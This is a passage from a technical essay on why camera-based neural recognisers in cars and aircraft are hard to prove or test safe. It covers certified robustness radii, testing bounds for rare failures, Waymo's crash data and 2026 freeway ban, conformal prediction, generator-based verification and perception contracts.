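As with the Lipschitz certificates, these radii are small if every pixel may change. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, lets each value change by about three-quarters of a brightness step. Letting every value change by two steps would require a radius of about 3.04. If the winning class gets 99% of the votes, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.3, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

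*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise. But changing the shape of the noise does not help much if every pixel may change. Consider a recogniser that uses only the average brightness of a picture. If each value receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about a third of a brightness step. With so many values, the noise in the average follows a bell curve almost exactly, whatever the shape of the noise in each value. An attacker can therefore overturn a 99% majority by brightening every value by slightly more than 2.33 times the average's standard deviation, which is again about three-quarters of a step. A certificate that relies only on the votes must hold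 even for such a recogniser.

For a fixed amount of noise, the certifiable change per value shrinks with the square root of the number of values. Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Each pixel of a 56 by 56 picture corresponds to 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 version, and averaging those 16 reduces the noise to a quarter. An engineer can therefore add about four times as much noise to the larger picture before it becomes as hard to recognise as the smaller one. The radius also becomes four times as large, which exactly offsets the greater number of values, so higher resolution leaves the guarantee per pixel unchanged.

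### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers of life-critical aircraft systems have traditionally aimed for failure probabilities of 10^−7 to 10^−9 on flights of one to ten hours. Under the 3/n bound, testers would need about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10^9 hours. That is 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running day and night.

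In 1993, Butler and Finelli made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. They called the problem intractable, but in a different sense from complexity theory. The number of tests grows only in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability, but testing is still infeasible when p is one in a billion.

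Testing faster than real time helps if a system rarely receives an input. They calculated that a system with one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years. Flight-control systems and typical camera-based recognisers receive at least ten inputs a second. At that rate, 3 × 10^9 hours of driving contain about 10^14 images. A large data centre might process these much faster than a car would record them, but someone would also need to know the right answer for each image.

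Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to establish a very low failure rate. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers can then measure each program's failure rate with a feasible number of tests and calculate the rate of joint failure.

But programs often fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Recognisers can also fail together. In the cluttered-scene experiment described earlier, three detectors of unrelated design all failed when other things hid most of the object. Combining a camera with radar may make joint failures rarer, but showing that they are rare enough takes as much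 testing as before. If joint failures occur once in 10^7 hours, a 100-year test will probably reveal none, even if that rate is a thousand times higher than independence would predict.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Premise 3 therefore has some force for aviation, since testing alone cannot show that a recogniser meets a target of 10^−9. Showing this requires other support, such as a proof or an argument about the design.

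These kinds of evidence can be combined. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either one per 100 million miles or one per billion miles, and the car drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who initially gave the lower rate a probability of 50% should now give it 71%. Someone who started at 99%, perhaps because of proofs about the software, should now be at 99.6%. The test adds little in either case, so most of the confidence in a very low failure rate must come from earlier evidence.

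### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

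The required mileage grows if deaths occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Less serious events are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's.

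Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, now has enough data for such comparisons. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent, and those that injured pedestrians 93% less frequent.

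The comparison includes too many crashes for chance to explain the difference. Bias is a greater concern, because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for this. But it makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag opened, and these were also 82% less frequent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a similar result over about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

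These figures are strong evidence against premise 3 as a general rule, because they measure actual harm on the road without requiring proof that the cars' recognisers label every image correctly. They do not settle the question of deaths. Waymo's total is slightly below RAND's minimum of 275 million miles, which applies only if there are no deaths, and the company considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

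### When the conditions change

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway service in other states, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)).

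The ban does not contradict the figures for injury crashes, because those cover only surface streets. Waymo left out freeways because it had driven too few miles on them. Its data could therefore show a large benefit in the city without showing how the cars would behave at a freeway construction site. The data is similarly limited on weather, since Waymo noted in an earlier edition of its analysis that the cities it then served get no appreciable snow.

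Even on familiar roads, the 3/n bound assumes that trials are independent. If three cars running the same software enter the same closed road, their failures are not independent. A thousand cars that pass one correctly marked construction site on the same day provide much less evidence than a thousand cars at different sites would.

Software updates cause another difficulty because, strictly speaking, each new version is a new system whose count of failure-free miles starts at zero. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The California DMV said that the November incidents happened despite the corrections that followed the recall, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo pools the miles of all versions, partly because splitting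 them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the version on the road next month.

### Error bounds for single outputs

An error rate describes a recogniser's average performance, but a braking system has to act on each image. Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The set is larger when the network is less certain, so the control program can respond more cautiously to those images.

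Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled images that were not used to train the network. The engineer scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right label, so worse predictions get higher scores. The engineer then takes the 950th lowest score, say 0.8. For a new image, the system returns every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "nobody" 0.10, the system returns "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

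The method also works for positions. The engineer can measure how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole pedestrian. If the 950th smallest of 999 such margins is 12 pixels, the system enlarges every new box by 12 pixels on every side. Some proofs about whole systems can use such bounds.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 lowest, in which case the set contains the right label. This argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

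Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails when conditions change. If the 999 images come from city streets and the new one comes from a freeway construction site, the new score is likely to rank higher than average. An image altered by an attacker is not exchangeable with ordinary ones either. Neighbouring video frames are also a problem, because they resemble each other far more than frames from different days do.

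Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over all images. If a tenth of them are night scenes, the sets could contain the right label for 98.9% of daytime images and only 60% of night images. An engineer can correct this by calibrating separately for day and night, provided there are enough labelled images of each. But the engineer can't do this for every circumstance that might matter, such as a child in dark clothes on a wet road.

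Higher confidence also needs more data. For a guarantee of 99.9%, the engineer needs at least 999 labelled images, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the minimum is about a billion images. With fewer, the only set that meets the guarantee contains every possible label, which gives the braking system no information.

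## What a proof about images has to specify

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes a specification for a neural network as a precondition on the input x, a run of the network r ← f(x), and a postcondition on the result r. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to a result that meets the postcondition. For local robustness, the precondition is that x is within, say, two brightness steps of a given photograph, and the postcondition is that r is "pedestrian". A verifier can work with both conditions because they are statements about numbers and labels.

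A manufacturer would like to prove a statement with the same postcondition but with the precondition "x shows a pedestrian". Premise 4 requires that precondition to be written as a condition on brightness values, and nobody has done this. Even if P equalled NP, a fast verifier would therefore have no formal statement to check.

A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, without a neural network, could not prove it correct either, because the same gap would remain. The packing-line program described earlier does not have this gap. Its library lists the corners of every machine part, so it is clear what counts as a correct answer. The theorems about the hardness of recognition also depend on such lists.

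### Requirements that nobody knows how to write

Phillip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works in the car industry, described the problem in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Engineers traditionally write code to meet requirements and then test it against them. With machine learning, he said, "you don't know how to write the requirements". Engineers supply labelled pictures instead, and training finds some way of reproducing the labels. If the pedestrians in the pictures are all test staff in orange safety shirts, the car may learn to detect orange rather than arms and legs. If training takes place in summer, the first person in a hat may confuse it.

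Labelled pictures could serve as the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) explores this idea by treating test data as the requirements. But 10,000 labelled photographs specify the right answer only for those photographs, so a program could meet the specification by memorising them.

It is sometimes unclear whether a picture contains a particular object. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked on self-driving cars, gives the examples of a picture showing only a bus's wheel and a picture showing a drawing of a bus. A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window is similarly ambiguous for a pedestrian detector. A specification can leave out ambiguous pictures, but the bigger obstacle is that nobody can describe even the clear cases in terms of pixels.

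### What small pixel changes leave out

Local robustness avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian by relying on a person's judgement. Someone labels a photograph "pedestrian", and the specification assumes that this label remains right for every image within the perturbation radius.

But the specification covers only changes that are small at every pixel. A camera movement that shifts the picture by one pixel can change values along the edge between a black coat and a white wall by 255 steps, far more than a radius of two. Pixels also change by more than the radius when the pedestrian turns round, snow falls, or a parked car hides the pedestrian's legs. A picture of an unfamiliar kind of object may not be close to any labelled photograph.

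A larger radius does not solve this, because the original picture's label may be wrong for pictures farther from it. Suppose adding a pedestrian in dark clothes to a night-time picture of an empty road changes each pixel by at most eight steps. The picture halfway between the two is within four steps of both. A recogniser that labelled both originals correctly and was locally robust at a radius of four would have to give the halfway picture two different labels.

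Engineers also cannot require robustness everywhere. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) deals with global specifications, which are not tied to particular images. The simplest global robustness specification would require any two images within two steps of each other to get the same label. But 128 such changes are enough to turn any digital image into any other, so only a recogniser that gives every image the same label could satisfy it. A useful specification has to allow the label to change somewhere, and deciding where again requires a definition of a pedestrian.

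Certifying every image in a test set does not help with the next image from the camera, because each certificate covers only photographs within a set radius of the certified image, and a new photograph almost never falls within it. Suppose the radius allows each brightness value to change by up to two steps, and sensor noise changes one value in a hundred by more than that between two photographs of the same motionless scene. If the noise is independent for each of a thumbnail's 3,072 values, the chance that the second photograph lies within the radius of the first is about one in 26 trillion. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions verified around reference images were too small to cover the images in a test set.

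A test set does support a statistical conclusion. If a verifier certifies 66% of 10,000 independently drawn images, the network is probably correct and locally robust on 65% to 67% of all images from the same source.

### Moving the camera

Some larger changes have an exact description. When a camera rolls about its line of sight, the picture rotates, and a formula gives the new position of every pixel. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses such formulas in a tool called VeriVis. Because pixel positions are whole numbers, the infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees produce only finitely many different pictures. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, testing at most 95,496 angles covers the whole range.

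VeriVis runs the network on every resulting picture. The number of runs does not depend on the network's complexity, so the NP-hardness of verification is not an obstacle. Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems, including commercial ones whose internal workings they could not inspect, on 12 such properties. They found thousands of violations and could verify the properties for 31.7% of the test images on average.

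A formula for pixel positions is not enough if the camera moves forwards or sideways, because near objects then shift more than distant ones and surfaces come into view that the photograph does not show. MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, therefore models rooms as dense three-dimensional clouds of points. A program calculates how the room looks from every camera position in a small range and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then has to prove that the network gives the correct label, out of 20, to every image within these limits.

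In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 MetaRoom properties and refuted six. But each property covers only a tiny range of camera motion, such as 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation in either direction. Covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 such proofs.

Larger ranges are difficult partly because separate limits for each pixel don't capture how the pixels change together. If a vertical black edge 32 pixels high moves by one pixel, a whole column turns from white to black. Separate limits also allow every other mixture of black and white in that column, so the verifier has to cover about four billion patterns. The proof also depends on the model of the room. If someone moves a chair, the real pictures may fall outside the limits.

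### Pictures from a generator

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a general form for such specifications. It starts from a set of possible states of the world. For a street, a state might list the positions of all pedestrians and cars, the lighting and the weather. A function g gives the images the camera could record in each state, and another function gives the quantity the network should report. The state then shows whether a pedestrian is present, so nobody has to define that in terms of pixels. The hard part is specifying g, which has to describe how every possible street looks to the camera.

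Engineers can approximate g with a generator, a neural network that produces pictures. They feed its output into the recogniser and verify the two as one network, whose only inputs are the few numbers that describe the scene. Having so few inputs makes verification much easier. If the proof fails, the verifier usually returns the numbers that cause the failure. *Generate and Verify* (2020) points out that the generator can turn these numbers into the picture on which the recogniser fails.

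Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The generator has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two are latent variables, which have no fixed meaning but account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the study reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey versions of 8 by 16. Each image therefore went from 216,000 numbers to 128, and the generator reduced these to four.

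The team divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering commands that the network could give in response to any picture from the generator. The team used those ranges to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, but only ones that the generator can produce.

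The proof may not cover any real pictures, because the generator's pictures form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and a real picture will almost never lie exactly on it. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured how far each of their 10,000 training pictures was from the closest one the generator could produce. On their scale, a distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black, or every pixel by about 23 brightness steps.

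One could narrow this gap by proving that the network also tolerates any change up to a distance r from a generated picture. The team left this combination of generated pictures and noise to future work. Someone would still have to show that new pictures lie within r of a generated one, and only observation can do that. If 3,000 new, independently drawn pictures all lay within r, the 3/n bound would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand fall outside it. The guarantee would then be partly a proof and partly a statistical estimate.

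If a generator produces pictures that never occur in reality, the proof becomes needlessly difficult. The team found such pictures at extreme values of the two latent variables, so it restricted each variable to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, which excludes 36% of their combined range. Leaving out pictures that do occur is more dangerous. One rejected generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have covered no picture in which a dash was visible. The chosen generator was better, but its training pictures also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

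The cGAN benchmark in the competition uses a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead of the car. The discriminator uses the image to estimate the distance. Each property holds if the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator throughout a small range of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one undecided.

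A proof of this kind shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong. If the generator draws every vehicle too small for its distance and the discriminator makes the matching mistake, the property still holds. If the property fails, someone has to look at the picture to find out which network is wrong.

### Learned fog

Weather is even harder to describe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives variation in snow as an example of a change with no simple mathematical expression. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses generators that learn such changes from examples. Given a clear photograph and a list of numbers z, a generator trained on fog produces a foggy version of the photograph. The verifier has to prove that the recogniser gives the right label to every version produced from a z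 of size at most δ.

The table shows, for several kinds of change, how many of 100 correctly labelled test images the verifier proved robust. The recognisers had ordinary training.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
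| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These results are hard to translate into driving conditions, because δ has no physical unit. The generator scales it differently for each picture, so δ = 0.1 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres. The generator also learned to imitate computer-generated fog rather than real fog.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. They cite a theorem that, if training goes well enough, the generator can come close to a real altered picture with high probability. As with the aircraft, this adds a statistical assumption to the proof. The specification can still help improve a recogniser. For handwritten digits at δ = 0.1, training with generated pictures raised the share of images proved robust from 62.4% to 86.6%.

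Computation is no longer the main obstacle for generator-based questions of this size, and faster verifiers would not make the generators more realistic. In the 2026 competition, six tools decided all 72 questions about slanted digits, and nine decided all 60 about the taxiing network.

### Letting a network define the category

Another approach is to use a trained network as the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network and suggests that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might supply one. A verifier could then prove that a manufacturer's recogniser reports a pedestrian whenever the specification network does. The specification network needs different training data to avoid sharing the recogniser's errors. But the proof still succeeds if both networks overlook people in wheelchairs.

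Geng and colleagues instead define regions by which of the recogniser's units are on or off. Images of the same category tend to switch the same units on and off, even if their pixels differ greatly. The specification requires every image with a certain on/off pattern to get a certain label. On handwritten digits, the patterns covered 84% of the data, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that involve fewer units and so cover more images. This solves the problem of regions that are too small, but it does not establish that the images in a region show the right object. The altered noise pictures described earlier, which networks confidently assign to ordinary categories, could share a pattern with real images.

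### Specifications for known hazards

A defender of formal verification can accept all of this and reply that engineers in any field rarely have complete specifications. For the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex, for example, the engineers wrote ten properties, such as the one about distant aircraft, instead of specifying the right advice for every possible encounter between two aircraft. Those ten properties were enough to reveal faults. Three tools in the 2026 competition decided all 186 questions about these networks, proving 139 and refuting 47.

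The competition also includes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long a mechanical component will last. Engineers do not know the exact remaining life when the network makes its estimate, but they can require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given sensor readings, or to move in the right direction when a reading changes. Pei and colleagues make the same argument for driving. Specifying the right steering angle for every road would amount to recreating a human driver's logic, but it is easy to require that the angle not change much when only the lighting does.

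A proof can be useful without covering everything. If a camera may tilt by two degrees on a rough road, a proof that such a tilt never makes the recogniser miss the pedestrians in a set of photographs excludes a known hazard for those photographs. But it does not show that the recogniser is correct on all street scenes. Someone also has to think of each hazard beforehand, and it might not occur to anyone to consider the hats. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers of safety-critical systems combine specification and verification with hazard analysis, redundancy and monitoring during operation.

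Partial specifications are also harder to write for cameras than for other sensors. The inputs of the collision-avoidance networks include distances and angles, so "the other aircraft is far away" is a simple inequality. For a camera, "the pedestrian is far away" is no easier to express in pixels than "there is a pedestrian". Engineers need a labelled photograph, a model of the scene or a generator to specify either one.

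Engineers can avoid pixels altogether by specifying what the vehicle must do. RoboticLab's *Open issues of validating AI components* describes an "anti-spec", which states what must not happen, and gives "avoid accidents" as the simplest example. A more precise version requires the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, which engineers can express in metres and seconds. They then have to work out what the recogniser must deliver for the car to do this. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a car that must identify every stop sign in a city early enough to stop comfortably, and notes that turning this into specific requirements for accuracy, robustness and training data is difficult.

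## Proving a system safe when its recogniser can err

Engineers who know how a car must move can work out how wrong its recogniser can be before the car becomes dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

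### Working backwards from the brake

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and needs 18.75 metres to stop. It must stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian standing in the road, so it must start braking at least 20.75 metres away. The recogniser estimates the pedestrian's distance 30 times a second, and the car moves half a metre between images. If the estimate is never more than 10% too high, the car will stop in time if it brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 23.4 metres. In the previous image the estimate was still above 23.4 metres, so the true distance was more than 21.27 metres. The car has moved half a metre since then, so it is still more than 20.77 metres away when it brakes.

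The recogniser can even miss the pedestrian in up to ten images in a row. The car then travels at most another 5 metres before it brakes, and a threshold of 28.9 metres allows for that. The proof uses a few lines of school physics and two assumptions about the recogniser, neither of which involves pixels.

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues call an assumption of this kind a perception contract. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) define it in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a contract M assigns to each true state x of the system a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. In the braking example, the set for a pedestrian 30 metres away contains every estimate up to 33 metres. A contract has to meet two conditions:

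- Conformance: in every relevant state x and every environment (such as the light or the weather), the recogniser's estimate belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe whenever all estimates belong to M(x), whichever ones they are.

If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. Engineers can prove correctness with long-established methods from control theory, but they have to test conformance. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a network verifier cannot check conformance, because a contract relates the network's output to the true state of the world, not to the network's input. Someone has to measure that state in a simulator or on an instrumented test track.

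Contracts therefore avoid two of the sceptic's premises. The coNP-completeness of local robustness does not matter if the safety proof does not require it. Premise 4 is also much weaker, because a car's distance from the centre of its lane is easy to define in metres, even though nobody can define a lane marking in pixels.

Network verifiers can still help with small disturbances to the image. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest calculating the largest estimation error the controller tolerates, then searching for the largest disturbance that keeps the network's error below it. To do this search, one can guess a size, compute the range of possible outputs, and halve the guess if the range is too wide. But their method assumes the network's estimates are exact for undisturbed images. They say it extends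 to networks with a known error bound, but that such a bound is generally very hard to find.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues tested perception contracts on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres. A neural network marks certain points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must abandon the landing if it leaves a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

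The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary. The method samples positions and lighting conditions at random, runs the perception software on them, and fits a contract that gives a centre and a radius for the estimates at each true position. It then computes a region that contains every path the aircraft could take if all estimates satisfied the contract. If part of this region lies outside the boxes, the method divides the starting positions, discards the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and repeats the process.

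The team wanted 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of estimates conform. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, the true share is at least p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, about 34,500 samples are needed to bring this lower bound within one percentage point of p̂. The team used 40,000 samples, and at least 91% of them had to conform. After 12 rounds of refinement, 92.4% did, and the computed region lay entirely inside the boxes.

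Li and colleagues then simulated 30 new landings in lighting that the method had kept, and all 30 succeeded. In lighting that it had discarded, eight out of ten failed. The method had also found a hazard that engineers might have overlooked: in normal ambient light, glare hid the runway points when the sun was at certain angles. In dim light, the same sun angles helped. For another set of starting positions, the method identified a combination of positions and lighting as unsafe, and all 30 test landings under those conditions failed.

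The weak point is that the proof requires every estimate to obey the contract, but the test requires only 90% to do so. In the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates conformed, so an average of about 14 per landing did not. The proof does not cover a landing with even one such estimate. One of the 30 flights left the computed region, although it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence that these landings are safe therefore comes largely from the simulations, and 30 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below one in ten.

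More testing could close much of this gap. By the 3/n bound, 300 simulated landings with no non-conforming estimates would show with 95% confidence that the proof applies to at least 99% of landings. But the contract would have to be wide enough to include rare, large errors, and the aircraft might then no longer be provably safe. Li and colleagues faced this trade-off with a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception software was so sensitive that they settled for 70% conformance. All 20 test flights succeeded in the conditions that the method had kept, and 19 of 20 failed in other conditions.

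All of these figures also assume that conditions in use resemble the sampled ones, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on drones that land on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft that year. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu named two tasks in landing: aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. Li and colleagues studied alignment. Checking for obstacles is closer to object recognition, and a contract for it would have to limit how long the recogniser can miss an object, as the ten-image limit does in the braking example.

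### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A contract limits the estimate for a known true state, but in a moving car only the estimate is known, and the controller needs the possible true states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore reverses the contract. The method looks for all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If a pedestrian seems to be 33 metres away and the estimate may be 10% too high, the car behaves as if the distance were 30 metres.

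Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control systems in different kinds of weather. In 45 scenarios, the original system had left its lane or come too close to the car ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and its trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets of possible states that were not fully reliable. Another neural network they had trained produced these sets, so the correction also has a learned component that can err. They describe the resulting guarantees as "semi-formal". Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested the idea on real hardware in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. A quadcopter with such a correction landed safely on a pad, while the version without it failed.

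The sets also have to be small, or the car will brake for no reason. Suppose distance estimates are accurate to within 1 metre for nearby objects and 8 metres for distant ones. A single bound of 8 metres would keep the car too far from nearby objects. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate conformal bound for each. It uses these bounds to compute which states a system can reach in two cases, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb a hill and a model racing car with a laser scanner.

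A guarantee for a whole trip requires more data than a guarantee for one image. To keep the chance of any violation in 100 steps to at most 5%, one can limit the chance at each step to 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 labelled examples. For a trip of 100,000 steps, the minimum is about two million.

### Other models of perception

Perception contracts are one of several ways to replace the camera and network with something simpler. Mitra and colleagues survey methods for verifying closed loops, in which the recogniser, controller and physical surroundings affect one another. They consider most realistic networks too large to verify directly, so the methods replace the network and differ mainly in what they replace it with.

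| What represents the camera and network | What the method establishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of each estimate for each true state | The probability of reaching an unsafe state | Aircraft taxiing, a car and a pedestrian |
| A perception contract | Safety if the estimates conform | Lane keeping, landing, formation flight |
| Any estimate at all | Which sequences of estimates keep the system safe | Aircraft taxiing |
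| A geometric model of the camera | Safety in the modelled scene | Drones, landing |
| An image generator joined to the network | Safety for generated images | Aircraft taxiing |
| A simulator with randomly varied scenes | A statistical estimate of safety | Driving, taxiing, drones |

Engineers can use the frequency-based method to estimate how likely an accident is, which is the question that matters most to the public. They count how often the recogniser confuses one state with another on a representative set of images. They then combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the vehicle, and a program calculates the probability of a collision.

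The result can be far too optimistic if errors persist from one image to the next. In the basic version of this method, the chance of an error depends only on the current state. If the recogniser misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, the calculated chance of five misses in a row is one in 100,000. But if one pedestrian in a hundred is someone the recogniser misses in every image, perhaps because of a dark coat, the true chance is at least one in a hundred. Engineers can add the coat to the description of the state only if they know it matters.

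Assuming that perception can produce any estimate avoids this problem. The program then derives the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that still guarantees safety. Engineers can use this condition as a requirement when they train the network. They can also check it while the vehicle is moving if it refers only to the estimates, since the vehicle does not know the true state.

### Networks that run again and again

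In a closed loop, the network runs repeatedly and each output affects the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a simple version of such a loop. A ReLU network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. No layer has more than four units. They asked whether any starting point in a given box ever leads to a forbidden region.

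The complexity depends on how the time limit is written. If a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols, as with tally marks, the question is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, 1,000 takes only ten digits and a billion takes 30. The question is then NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose yes-answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. Without a limit, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every network.

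The proof builds networks that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each network stores a tape of zeros and ones as a single number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. The number is at most 1/2 if the tape starts with 0 and at least 3/4 if it starts with 1, and this gap lets ReLUs read the leading digit. To move on to the next digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it just read, which turns 31/64 into 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4.

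As in the reduction from 3-SAT, the box also contains numbers that do not encode anything. The network's fourth number permanently records that it has read an invalid digit, so these starting points cannot produce a false result. The network therefore reaches the forbidden region exactly when the Turing machine stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine stops.

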